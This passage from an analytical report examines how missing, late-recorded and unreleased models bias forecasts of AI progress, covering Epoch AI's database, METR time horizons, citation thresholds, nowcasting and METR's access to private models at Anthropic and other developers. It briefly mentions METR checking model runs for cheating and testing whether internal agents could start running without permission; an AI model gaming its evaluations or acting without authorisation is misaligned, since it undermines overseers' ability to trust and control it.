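| 1/1,000 to 1/100 | 0.9% | 6.8% |

If models within each band keep the same typical size, lowering *k* from 1 to 0.5 gives 7.6 times as many models in the bottom band. It also removes a quarter of the models in the top band, because total compute stays fixed. This is awkward because the database is most complete in the top band.

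Kumar and Manning do not know the right value of *k*, so they keep it between 0.9 and 1.1 in the main forecast and try lower values only in an appendix. They advise governments to look at the forecast's whole interval, since its upper end is less likely to be too low. But the interval reflects uncertainty about growth rates and other inputs, not about missing models, so there is no particular reason to expect its upper end to be high enough.

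The forecast has matched early counts closely. Epoch AI had found 24 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2024, and the forecast gave 23. By April 2025 there were about 30 above 10²⁵ and two above 10²⁶. Linear interpolation between the forecast's medians for the ends of 2024 and 2025 gives 29 and two for that month. These tests are weak because Kumar and Manning published in April 2025 and had set the size of 2024's largest model to its known value. Their intervals also contained every count from 2020 to 2023, but those were counts of notable models, so that check could not show whether the database was missing models.

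Nobody appears to have published a comparison of the forecast with later counts. It predicts 77 models above 10²⁵ FLOP (51 to 119) and 24 above 10²⁶ (12 to 38) by the end of 2026. Epoch AI's citation and cost tests for notable models are now stricter, so the forecast could look too high against its current list simply because fewer models qualify.

### Which models METR measures

METR's time-horizon trend uses far fewer models than Epoch AI's compute trends, so each decision to include or exclude a model affects it more. METR intends to cover public frontier language models but does not have the staff to test them all. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, each evaluation usually takes at least one to two weeks. Staff use practice tasks to equip the model with suitable tools, run it about 1,000 times on the real tasks, and check the results for cheating.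 Open-weight models also need a hosting company that will not store METR's private tasks.

METR prioritizes evaluations that help it assess the risks of autonomous AI, and sometimes tests a model to answer a research question or out of curiosity. It warns readers not to treat its results as "a complete record of the most capable models". In May 2026, its list of recent models without a time horizon included Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5.

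A trend in the best available model is meant to ignore models that fall short of the record, so leaving them out does not distort it. This answers the possible criticism that METR makes progress look faster than it is by mostly adding models it expects to advance the frontier. METR has also measured some models that were unlikely to set a record, including DeepSeek-V3, several Qwen models and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b.

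METR causes a more serious problem when it skips a model that would have set a record. GPT-5.5 may have been such a model, since it did far better on AISI's hacking tasks than the earlier trend predicted. The measured record then stays too low until METR tests a better model, so a capability appears to arrive later than it did.

A single model can also change a forecast. In January 2026, the longest measured horizon was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5, and the median forecast of Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, was 24 hours by the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, then scored about 12 hours. By March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) judged that forecast much too conservative. The increase from five hours to 12 implies a doubling every two months, but the 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours,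 which allows anything from almost no progress to nearly four doublings.

### Why METR's doubling time fell

In March 2025, Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025) and their METR colleagues estimated that the time horizon of frontier models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. By 2026 the usual figure was about four months, the rate that Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives for the plot METR replaced in November 2026. The new plot, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), has a doubling time of 3.6 months.

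METR considered its measurements above 16 hours unreliable until it added longer tasks. Going from 16 hours to a working month of 167 hours takes about 3.4 doublings. That is 24 months at the 2025 rate of one doubling every seven months, 13.5 months at the four-month rate, and 12 months at the latest rate. Most of the change in forecasts therefore came from the drop in doubling time from seven months to four.

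Much of that fall comes from leaving out older models. The seven-month figure covers 2019 to early 2025, while the faster rate covers models from 2024 on, so forecasters who switched from seven months to four were partly switching to a different period. METR suggested in 2025 that the doubling time might have dropped to between three and five months in 2024. According to *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, that suggestion rested on only six data points, and results from later models confirmed it.

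METR also changed the tasks. Most of the original ones took people eight hours or less, which made it hard to tell the best models apart. In January 2026 METR added longer tasks and removed flawed ones, but the early 2026 version had only about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours. In November it added much longer and more open-ended ones. METR considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty in its results, often a factor of two in either direction.

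The choice of tasks and other details of the method often affect estimates for the newest models most, so they can change the slope of the trend. When METR excluded publicly available tasks, most models' time horizons changed by 5–10%, but Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, from 12 hours to just over seven. Correcting a curve-fitting mistake lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and affected earlier ones less.

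A line between two models shows how much this could matter. If horizons double six times in two years, the doubling time is four months. Lowering only the last model's horizon by 20% raises the doubling time to 4.2 months, and lowering that horizon by 40% raises it to 4.6. The effect is smaller when many models determine the line. Changes like these could explain the drop from 4 months to 3.6, but not the drop from 7 to 4. The drop to 3.6 may not reflect anything new, because the title of the LessWrong post about the January version gives tenfold growth a year, which is the same as doubling every 3.6 months.

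Task length is also an uneven measure of how hard a task is for AI. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-analysed METR's results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that each doubling in length makes a task harder by the same amount. Fithian found that tasks that take people two to 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI. Moving from three-minute to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier than moving from 30-minute to five-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

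This could have exaggerated progress while the best models were passing through that range. But it cannot explain fast growth since early 2025, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet already had a horizon of about 50 minutes by then. If anything, the more recent doublings were harder to achieve.

The human completion times are also uncertain, but this seems to have little effect on the trend. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for failed human attempts and for times based on few attempts or on guesswork. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons were much less certain, and a systematic error in the human times could make them too high or too low by a factor of 2.3. At 3.6 months per doubling, that would shift a forecast by a little over four months. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR's most skilled testers attempted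 the hardest tasks, but this bias remains untested.

After allowing for all this, most of the speed-up since 2024 looks real. AISI's hacking horizons and the ECI, which use different tests, also began rising faster. Some evidence from inside a developer also supports this. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before (interval 1.3 to 3 times), though Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence. The public measures are less independent than they look, because METR, AISI and Epoch AI all test many of the same released models.

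### Test tasks and real work

A trend can be real on METR's tasks and still mislead forecasters about other work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) argues that benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark, and that models do far worse on messy tasks in real jobs. Naam compared time horizons extrapolated from ECI scores with data from OpenAI and Google on their own use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. For the frontier on 1 September 2026, the extrapolation gives 26.7 hours, while OpenAI's data imply about 12 minutes.

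These ratios rely on a conversion from ECI scores rather than on horizons METR measured, and they leave out Anthropic, which has published less data. METR has long cautioned that its tasks are cleaner than paid work and that models do worse on messier tasks. METR's November update supports part of Naam's case. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful.

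If real-world horizons are always 33 times shorter, models will reach any given length of real task about five doublings later than METR's trend implies, or 18 months at the latest doubling rate. Naam finds that the gap is widening, which would mean a longer delay. This error makes forecasts too early, the opposite of the error from leaving out unreleased models. It may be smaller for hacking than for research, because a computer can often check whether a break-in succeeded.

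### Models that no rule can restore

All these tests select from models already recorded. Cottier and colleagues preferred the top-ten rule because it depends only on whether the database contains the frontier models, but a forecaster worried about unreleased models cannot check whether it does.

No version of the test would detect hidden models pulling further ahead of public ones in compute. As an invented example, suppose developers' largest hidden models used as much compute as the largest public ones at first, and three times as much three years later. The top 3, 5, 10 and 20 public models could all show compute growing 4.4-fold a year, while the compute of the largest models, including hidden ones, grew 6.3-fold a year.

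Sevilla and colleagues found that compute was growing more slowly for large-scale models than for other models. They suggested that a chip shortage, the difficulty of building large computing clusters or limited budgets might explain this. They also suggested that companies might have trained larger models without publishing the results, but none of their alternative cutoffs could test that.

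## Citation counts and reporting delays

Models that are public but not yet noticed are easier to study than hidden ones, because most of them turn up eventually. Some are missing from the database because Epoch AI's staff have not found them yet. Others are already in the database but do not count as notable until enough researchers have cited them, which can take years.

### How fast citations build up

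A citation test uses a paper's total so far, so a recent paper can fail today and pass in a few years though its merit hasn't changed. *Citation Analysis of Computer Systems Papers* (2023) tracked papers in computer systems, a field close to AI, for five years. Among papers that collected at least ten citations in that time, the first citation took 6.24 months on average, the second came 2.91 months later, and the tenth came 1.86 months after the ninth. Citations come faster as a paper becomes known, but usually not by much. After five years, only 26 papers were gaining more than ten citations a month. At ten a month, a paper needs over eight years to reach 1,000 citations and almost 42 to reach 5,000. One paper gained 147 a month, and even at that rate it would need 34 months to reach 5,000.

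Papers in machine learning are cited more, but few come close to these thresholds. *Has ACL Lost Its Crown?* (2025) counted 6.58 million citations to 60,406 papers from seven leading AI conferences, or about 109 each. A threshold of 1,000 is nine times that average, and 5,000 is 46 times. *Do top conferences contain well cited papers or junk?* (2019) found that five years after publication, 23% of the 2014 papers at CVPR, a leading computer vision conference, had more than 100 citations, but only seven had more than 1,000.

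None of the 2008 papers from the seven conferences in that study had passed 1,000 citations after five years, so the threshold became easier to reach in six years. One likely reason is that researchers keep writing more papers, each with its own list of references. The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025), an annual review from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, puts the number of AI publications at 102,000 in 2013 and 242,000 in 2023. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) found that the average time to reach 100 citations fell from 1,100 days to 400 among the most-cited fifth of computer vision papers.

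The oldest papers don't always have the most citations. *Beyond Content* (2025) found that citation totals were highest for papers from 2017 at NeurIPS and ICML, two of the main machine-learning conferences, and for papers from 2015 at ICLR, a third. The paper attributes these peaks to breakthroughs around that time. A fixed citation threshold is most likely to exclude the newest papers, but it can also exclude old ones published when the field was small.

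Some good papers will never reach a citation threshold. According to *Nine Million Book Items and Eleven Million Citations* (2019), 80% of journal articles and conference papers have their best year for citations within five years of publication. A paper with 2,000 citations at its peak may never reach 5,000. Some papers are recognized late, but *On the categorization of scientific citation profiles in computer sciences* (2015) found that only 3.7% of computer science papers had a single peak five or more years after publication, while another 23.5% had several peaks.

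### From 1,000 citations to 5,000

In February 2024, Epoch AI's *Epoch Database Guide* required over 1,000 citations, as the 2022 study had. A script updated the counts from Semantic Scholar, a search engine for research papers, on the first of each month, so a model could become notable without anyone reviewing it again. By June 2026, Epoch AI's inclusion rules required over 5,000 citations.

It is unclear when or why Epoch AI made the change. Its changelog doesn't mention it, but the last entry is from July 2025, so the change probably came later. The main data page doesn't help date it, because the page listed 1,000 citations in September 2025 and April 2026 and still did in July 2026, after the rules had changed. A forecaster who relied on that page after the change would have misunderstood which models the notable subset contains.

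Recent papers take much longer to reach a threshold of 5,000 citations than one of 1,000. A paper that gains 100 citations a month reaches 1,000 after ten months and 5,000 after 50. If its citations accelerate so that the total grows with the square of its age, reaching 5,000 takes only about 2.2 times as long as reaching 1,000.

The new threshold's effect on a compute trend depends on whether Epoch AI applied it to old entries. If it did, low-compute academic models with between 1,000 and 5,000 citations lost notable status in every period, unless they passed another test. The average compute of notable models would then rise throughout, with less effect on the slope. If Epoch AI applied the threshold only to new entries, the older low-compute models stayed, while their recent equivalents have to wait for more citations. The average would then rise only at the recent end, making the trend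 too steep and forecasts based on it too early.

The AI Index, which uses Epoch AI's data, offers some indirect evidence on whether old models were checked against the new citation threshold. In March 2025, Stanford HAI's chart had 285 notable models from 2016 to 2020. In February 2026, the same chart in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) had 259, and the count for 2018 alone had dropped from 51 to 37. Finding more old models can only raise these numbers, so Epoch AI probably removed, reclassified or redated some entries, although the chart may also leave out models with no recorded form of access. A stricter citation test would explain such revisions, but so would ordinary corrections, and nothing shows that Epoch AI checked every old entry against the new threshold.

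### Does the delay affect the frontier?

Leading commercial models mostly do not need citations to count as notable, because they qualify through cost, users or performance. Of the 95 notable models from 2025 that Stanford HAI counted in February 2026, 87 came from industry. Even under the old citation threshold, a paper published on the first day of 2025 would have needed about 75 citations a month to qualify by then, so few of the 95 can have qualified that way. Epoch AI's frontier subset ranks models by compute alone, and neither the ECI nor METR's time horizons use citations. Someone forecasting when the best public model will cross a capability threshold can therefore mostly ignore the citation lag.

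Citation and reporting delays distort forecasts more when the forecasts are based on the average notable model. Suppose half of each year's notable models use a hundredth as much compute as the other half, and the low-compute half of the latest year has not yet qualified as notable. The average for that year, on a logarithmic scale, is then ten times too high. If true growth is 4.4-fold a year, a line fitted to the last five yearly averages shows sevenfold growth, and the forecast time for a hundredfold increase falls from 37 months to 28. A line fitted to 16 years of averages is barely affected, showing 4.6-fold growth.

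Academic models are the clearest case of late recognition. Stanford HAI found no notable models from academia alone in 2024, but warned that this did not mean universities had produced none, since important papers can take years to become prominent. This lag cannot be the whole explanation, because the previous year's edition, Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024), counted 15 academic models among the 89 from 2023, and those papers had also had little time to collect citations. Universities may have fallen behind, or Epoch AI may have judged their models differently.

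A single citation threshold is also much harder to pass in some fields than in others. In the 2019 comparison of conferences, a quarter of the papers at ICRA, a robotics conference, had fewer than five citations after five years. *Has ACL Lost Its Crown?* reports an average of 230 citations per paper at ICLR and 37 at IJCAI, a broader AI conference. A paper on a specialised model that matters for safety, for example in biology or hacking, may have few potential readers and so few citations, however capable the model is.

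A model with too few citations could still qualify through its performance on a recognised benchmark, but one way for a benchmark to be recognised is to have at least 100 citations. The most-cited vision papers take over a year to get that many, so a new test of a dangerous capability could easily take longer. Epoch AI also accepts benchmarks with ten submissions from three research groups, or with a peer-reviewed paper, and its staff can make exceptions. They counted the weather model GraphCast as state of the art although its developers had compared it with other models on a weather database rather than a standard benchmark.

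Researchers usually cite papers, so a model without one is unlikely to qualify for Epoch AI's database through citations. An expensive chatbot with millions of users can still qualify through its cost or user numbers. But if a small company spends $200,000 adapting an open-weight model for hacking and describes it only on a web page, the model has to set a record or be noticed by Epoch AI's staff to be included. A forecast based on the database could therefore give too late a date for when specialised or open-weight models will cross a threshold.

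Forecasters can avoid the citation test by using the full database, which includes models that Epoch AI found while researching biology and algorithmic progress, whether or not they are notable. But this database covers some fields better simply because Epoch AI studied them.

### How late the database runs

Epoch AI aims to add prominent models within days, though others can take months. On its main data page, the target for major models is longer, at two weeks, and Epoch AI adds the rest periodically during literature reviews. These time frames are targets, not measured delays.

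Successive editions of the AI Index give a rough measure of the actual delay, because each one counts the models from earlier years again. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2023* (2023) counted 38 models for 2022, and three editions later the count for that year had risen to 91.

| Release year | First count | One edition later | Two editions later | Three editions later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
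| 2022 | 38 | – | 86 | 91 |
| 2023 | 89 | 105 | 119 | |
| 2024 | 61 | 98 | | |
| 2025 | 95 | | | |

These revisions can reverse the apparent trend. In its 2025 report, Stanford HAI counted 61 notable models for 2024, down 42% from 105 in 2023, and suggested that larger training runs and the difficulty of finding new methods might be responsible. A year later, revisions had reduced that fall to 18%. The 2026 edition reported another decline, from 98 models in 2024 to 95 in 2025, but the 2024 models had had an extra year to enter the database. The first counts for those two years rose by 56%, from 61 to 95.

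Late discovery may not explain all of this growth. The September 2025 data page includes a cost test for notability that the 2024 guide lacks. Adding that test would have made some recent models notable even if they were already in the database.

### Estimating the models still to come

Epidemiologists have the same problem with recent infections, because some patients who are already ill have not yet appeared in the records. Their solution is called *nowcasting*. *Baseline nowcasting methods for handling delays in epidemiological data* begins with a "reporting triangle", a table like the one above, with a row for each date when cases occurred and a column for each length of delay. The older rows show what share of cases usually arrives by a given age. The simplest correction divides the latest count by that share:

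*estimated total = models seen so far / share usually reported by that age*.

If the database has 30 models from a recent period, and 60% of a period's models have usually been entered by that point, the estimated total is 30/0.6 = 50. Even if each model independently has exactly a 60% chance of having been entered, the 95% range for the total is roughly 39 to 61. The 60% is also uncertain. At 50% the estimate would be 60 models, and at 75% it would be 40.

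An undercount like this is serious for a forecast of how many models will exist. If the true number grows by half each year, a forecaster who starts from a count that is 60% complete will predict that each later total is reached about 15 months after it actually is.

When the data cover several ages, the share can be built up in steps. *Nowcasting by Bayesian Smoothing* adapts the chain-ladder method, which comes from insurance, where companies have to estimate claims that customers have not yet made. Applied to the AI Index table, the method works as follows:

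- Between the first and second counts, the 2023 and 2024 models together grew from 150 to 203, a factor of 1.35.
- Between the second and third, the 2023 models grew from 105 to 119, a factor of 1.13.
- Between the third and fourth, the 2022 models grew from 86 to 91, a factor of 1.06.

Multiplying the three gives 1.62, so the 95 models from 2025 should eventually become about 154. This estimate depends heavily on which year's models it is based on. Using only the 2023 models for the first step gives 134, and using only the 2024 models gives 183. If the 2025 count grew as much as the 2022 count did, it would reach nearly 230. The Epoch AI data behind the first two editions may also date from before the end of the year each covered, which would make early coverage look worse than it was.

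A better estimate would need more frequent counts. Epoch AI updates its downloadable file every day, so anyone who saved copies could record when each model first appeared and when it became notable. Epoch AI may already have the copies needed, since in 2024 a script was saving a full backup every month.

The method assumes that models enter the database as quickly as before. *A modelling approach for correcting reporting delays in disease surveillance data* describes how, during an outbreak, greater awareness can shorten delays and overloaded clinics can lengthen them. Epoch AI's weekly automated search could likewise shorten delays, and a surge in new models could lengthen them. If 80% of models were now recorded by the age when 60% used to be, the 30 models would imply a total of about 38, not 50. If developers became slower to publish details and only 40% were recorded by that age, the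 true total would be 75. *Nowcast-It* allows the delay pattern to change over time, but a forecaster can measure a new pattern only after enough late entries have arrived.

The inclusion rule must also stay the same, because a change in the rule can look like a change in delay. A reporting triangle that mixes counts from 1,000-citation and 5,000-citation thresholds would give the wrong share.

Even a perfect correction gives only the number of missing models, not their abilities. Prominent models enter the database first, so the 20 late arrivals in the example would probably be less capable on average than the 30 already listed. Assuming they are equally capable would exaggerate the chance that one of them has already crossed a dangerous threshold, although a specialised model among them still might have.

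Nowcasting also corrects only for models that somebody will eventually report. Suppose the developers of those 20 late models stop announcing such models. After a few years, the records would show an initial count of 30 that never grew, so the estimated share already reported would rise to 100%. The correction would then fall to zero, and the database would look complete while missing 40% of models.

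## Evidence from inside companies on unreleased models

Nowcasting cannot recover models that nobody ever announces, so outsiders have to learn about them from people with inside access, mostly company staff but also a few independent researchers. In the cases they describe, developers were between one and ten months ahead of the public, but they do not all measure this lead between the same events.

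### GPT-4, o1 and Claude Mythos Preview

Two of the longest known lags come from OpenAI. According to Buck's 2026 post *How useful is the information you get*, on the blog of the AI safety group Redwood Research, OpenAI finished pretraining GPT-4 (the main stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text) about seven months before releasing it. OpenAI also kept o1, its first reasoning model, secret for ten months. Buck counts from November 2023, when an OpenAI project nicknamed Q* already existed, to o1's release in September 2024.

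Anthropic described Claude Mythos Preview much sooner, publishing evaluation results a month after deploying the model internally, but it did not make the model generally available.

| Model | Clock starts | Clock stops | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | End of pretraining | Public release | About 7 months |
| o1 | Earliest known date for Q* | Public release | 10 months |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Internal deployment | Published evaluation results | 1 month |

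The figures in this table are not comparable enough to show a fall from ten months to one. The Mythos Preview figure leaves out the time between pretraining and internal deployment, as well as the time the public waited for a model of the same ability. The o1 figure may include months of work on turning an early result into a product. Buck dates Q* to November 2023 at the latest, so the underlying method could be older than that.

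The starting point a forecaster should use depends on the danger. A model that has just finished pretraining has not yet learned to refuse harmful requests, so it could already reveal dangerous knowledge. But it may not be able to carry out a long cyberattack until further training has taught it to work as an agent.

Buck picked GPT-4 and o1 as big examples of private capabilities, so their lags are probably longer than typical. But nobody can calculate the full lag for a model that is still private. Suppose a company releases eight models two months after finishing them and still has two others in private use after six months. The average lag is two months for the released models but at least 2.8 months for all ten, and the second figure keeps growing until the company releases the last two or the public gets something as good.

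### What inside information is worth

Buck's post is mainly about a different number, which comes from a hypothetical choice. An outside researcher can either take a job at a frontier company, with access to its private information, or get a crystal ball that shows what the researcher would otherwise know *n* months from now. Buck would be indifferent between them at about 2.5 months. The company staff Buck asked gave a similar median answer, though nobody has surveyed staff properly.

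Buck's 2.5-month figure estimates how useful inside information is for making AI go well, and most of that usefulness has little to do with capabilities. A forecaster who treated it as the internal–public lag and moved every date 2.5 months earlier would be misreading it. Buck ranks knowledge of safety work highest, including how companies train a model's character and how they respond to signs of misalignment. Knowledge of capabilities comes second, and knowledge of algorithms last. Some of the safety information might never come out, so a job at a company could be worth several months of foresight even if the company released every model on the day it was finished.

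Two other things make the estimate lower than the capability lag. Buck already hears a lot of industry gossip, so the estimate compares an employee with a well-connected outsider rather than with someone who reads public databases. An employee also sees only some of one company's secrets. If three companies each had a model four months ahead of the public, an employee of one would know about only that company's model, while a four-month crystal ball would show all three. The job would then be worth less than four months of foresight, even though the lag at each company was four months.

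Buck thinks companies now release models fairly soon after training and evaluating them, so staff don't learn about new capabilities much earlier than outsiders. Staff can also misjudge models. ChatGPT's success surprised the people who built it, and DeepSeek-V3 was better than most employees of American companies seem to have expected. Insiders therefore date a capability from when somebody noticed it, which may be later than when it first existed.

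Buck also doubts that companies have many important algorithmic secrets, because open-weight models are not far behind closed ones. That small gap is weak evidence of how far unreleased models are ahead of released ones. As Buck acknowledges, developers probably trained open-weight models partly on the outputs of stronger models. This training helps open-weight models keep up with the models developers can query, however far ahead the unreleased ones are.

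At the recent pace of 14 ECI points a year, 2.5 months of progress amounts to 2.9 points, about the same as the margin of error on one leading model's score. Even if Buck's figure were a true capability lag, it would be hard to detect by comparing one private model with one public model.

### METR's access to four companies

An outside tester with access to private models could measure the lag directly. METR came close to doing this for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and shared private information about capabilities and the pace of progress. METR evaluated these models and some public ones.

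METR wanted to find out whether AI agents inside the companies could start running without permission. Its executive summary doesn't give a figure for the lag, and METR tried not to invite comparisons between the companies' capabilities.

Any such comparison would depend on which public model METR used as the reference. The best documented model may be one that only its developer and a few partners can use, as Mythos Preview was. A private model no better than the best documented one could still be months ahead of anything on general release. It could also be ahead of the ECI trend line, since Epoch AI's trend data leave out Mythos Preview.

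The exercise could have had its own survivorship problem, because until a company approved the use of its private information, it could withdraw without METR telling the public. Companies that stayed could redact or anonymize that information, and METR disclosed these changes only when it judged the redactions highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. A company with a model far ahead of public ones would have had the most to hide. The four that stayed include the developers of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, so details withheld by participants are a bigger concern here than the possible absence of a company that withdrew.

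METR tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026. If both exercises used the same tests on the best private and public models, the results could show whether the gap between the two groups was growing.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's next exercise covered a single company in more depth. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR could talk to Anthropic's researchers between 12 August and 29 October 2026, and could see the company's private training data and how its unreleased models had scored on benchmarks. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself, so it relied on Anthropic's scores.

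The main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI. In METR's main analysis, AECI scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (interval 1.5 to 2.8). *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) quotes METR as finding that Anthropic made about as much benchmark progress in the past year as in the two years before.

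That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. It leaves out error from the choice of models, including error caused by missing models, and uncertainty about how the difficulty of test tasks is distributed. When METR varied the assumed distribution, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

The table below shows what these figures would mean for a capability that was two years away at the old pace.

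| Acceleration | Where the figure comes from | Time to reach the capability |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | Lowest estimate under other assumptions about difficulty | 21.8 months |
| 1.5 | Lower end of the main interval | 16.0 months |
| 1.7 | Earlier estimate, without the newest internal models | 14.1 months |
| 1.9 | METR's main analysis | 12.6 months |
| 2.8 | Upper end of the main interval | 8.6 months |
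| 2.9 | Highest estimate under other assumptions about difficulty | 8.3 months |

Mowshowitz took the 1.7 from Anthropic's documentation for a Claude Haiku model and reports that adding recent internal models raised it to 1.9. In this example, adding those models makes the date a month and a half earlier, while the assumption about task difficulty can move it by more than a year.

This comparison is the closest available to a direct measurement of how unreleased models change a capability trend, but the newer estimate also covers a later period, so the difference may partly reflect timing. If the two figures represented public and internal progress over the same period, internal progress would be 12% faster, and the lag of public models behind internal ones would grow by about six weeks a year. Both figures are far too uncertain to establish that with confidence.

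Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at public models could see one jump at Mythos Preview and otherwise no change of pace. The later internal models continue the faster trend, which makes that reading much less plausible.

The difference between a jump and a faster pace grows with the distance to the threshold. Suppose a jump brings models forward by six months of progress at the old pace. A capability that was two years away is now 1.5 years away, and one that was five years away is now 4.5 years away. If the pace has doubled instead, they are 1 and 2.5 years away. Even one or two private models can help a forecaster choose between the two explanations.

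Unreleased models also need dates comparable to those of public models. Brinsa describes METR using the day when a model became available to most Anthropic employees. A forecaster who used this date for unreleased models but the release date for public ones could make progress look faster than it was. If public models came out two months after employees got access, a year's progress from a public model to a later unreleased one would appear to take ten months, making it look 20% faster.

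### Reasons the speed-up could be smaller, or larger

Anthropic's rate of progress could have doubled while the frontier as a whole sped up less. A company that starts the year 4 points behind the leader and catches up while the leader gains 14 points has gained 18, nearly 30% more. Brinsa notes that a relatively slow stretch for Anthropic before late 2025 could have made the later increase look larger. The AECI is therefore better evidence of when Anthropic will reach a threshold than of when the first developer will.

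The tests may also favour Anthropic's models. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* cautioned, in discussing Mythos Preview, that Anthropic might optimize more for its internal benchmarks, which would inflate its scores relative to Epoch AI's. It also suggested that the jump could be temporary if Anthropic had used an unusual amount of compute. Chan and Huamani report that METR later confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the wider acceleration. METR was less sure that the speed-up applied beyond well-specified tasks that a computer can grade.

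Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates an earlier 90% acceleration in the best ECI scores to April 2024, about when METR's comparison period begins, so the baseline was already fast. A forecaster who fits one straight line to data from 2022 onward would average over both changes of pace and predict that the next thresholds will arrive later than they do, even with a complete list of models.

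Most of METR's team settled on a doubling after seeing evidence that is not public. METR says Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could tell readers when an important finding depended on redacted material, but much of that material had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders can check the argument from the AECI, but they have to trust METR's judgement on the rest. According to Brinsa, METR thought readers had to do this "much more than would be ideal."

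The redactions probably did not hide a completely different picture, since METR was free to share its highest-level conclusions. Outsiders also had some warning. Mowshowitz notes that about six weeks earlier, Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5-fold in its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5. Still, METR's staff had not expected a substantial acceleration, and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15-fold to 1.3-fold this year.

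### A threshold that outsiders could not date

METR's access also exposed a disagreement over whether Anthropic had already crossed a threshold. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic estimated that AI was speeding up its research by a factor of less than two. Brinsa reports that the private version was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two, which it considered more likely to be too high than too low, but it also called a figure above two plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators.

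In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of 15 July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR published the review on 5 November, nearly four months later. Someone who accepted Anthropic's August statement would have recorded no crossing, and outsiders could question that only because Anthropic was unusually open.

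Under Anthropic's safety policy, progress counts as dramatically accelerated if capabilities are advancing, or Anthropic expects them to advance, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. AI automation must also be a plausible cause. Anthropic wrote in a stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concluded from METR's public report that Anthropic had already met it. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted report.

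They are arguing over a small difference, but a threshold defined by a rate of progress is especially hard to date. A model can pass a hacking test in an afternoon, but it takes several models to show that the pace of progress has doubled. Even people inside the company will therefore measure the doubling well after it first occurs.

### Is the lag growing?

Buck expected competition to shorten the lag in the near term. OpenAI's lead has narrowed since ChatGPT came out, and competition would probably stop it from keeping a leading model private for seven months again. But if one company pulls well ahead, it will feel less pressure to release its models. Buck thinks this could happen once AI models speed up their developer's own research.

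Signs emerged late in 2026 that companies had become more reluctant to release models. More than two dozen sources familiar with internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI told Axios that both companies had private models far more powerful than their public ones and had struggled to make them safe enough to release (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*). Some people at the companies were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use or whether to train new ones at all.

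The number of sources makes a substantial gap likely. But "far more powerful" doesn't give the length of the gap in months, and anonymous employees who want their companies to slow down may describe it more strongly than their colleagues would. Mills also points to public achievements, including a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that an Anthropic mathematician presented using an unreleased version of Claude. The proof shows what a private model can do in mathematics, but not how long the public will wait for a model that can do the same.

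In their replies to Axios, the companies described two kinds of delay that affect forecasts differently. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases. Slower releases lengthen the lag between when a capability first exists and when the public can use it, but they don't change when it first exists. Anthropic said it had delayed pretraining for a recent model to improve security. Delaying pretraining also postpones the capability itself, so a forecaster who saw only a late release and attributed it to secrecy would date the capability too early.

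Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, expects the lag to grow for commercial reasons as well. Before a release, a company has to build safeguards against misuse, design a product, deal with lawyers and cloud partners, and train the model in skills such as making slides. A model that only helps with AI research needs much less of this work. Releases may also become unpopular if each new model threatens more jobs, and the leading company may expect to earn more by reaching superintelligence first than by selling its current models.

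Cotra's calculations suggest how valuable a private research model could be. Cotra treats capability as the product of training compute and algorithmic efficiency. If the two had been growing equally fast on a logarithmic scale, efficiency would have to grow three times as fast as before to double the overall pace without faster growth in compute, though Cotra allows for a range of two to three times. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and compute for experiments. If these matter equally and experimental compute does not change, labour has to increase by the square of the speed-up in efficiency growth, or four to nine times.

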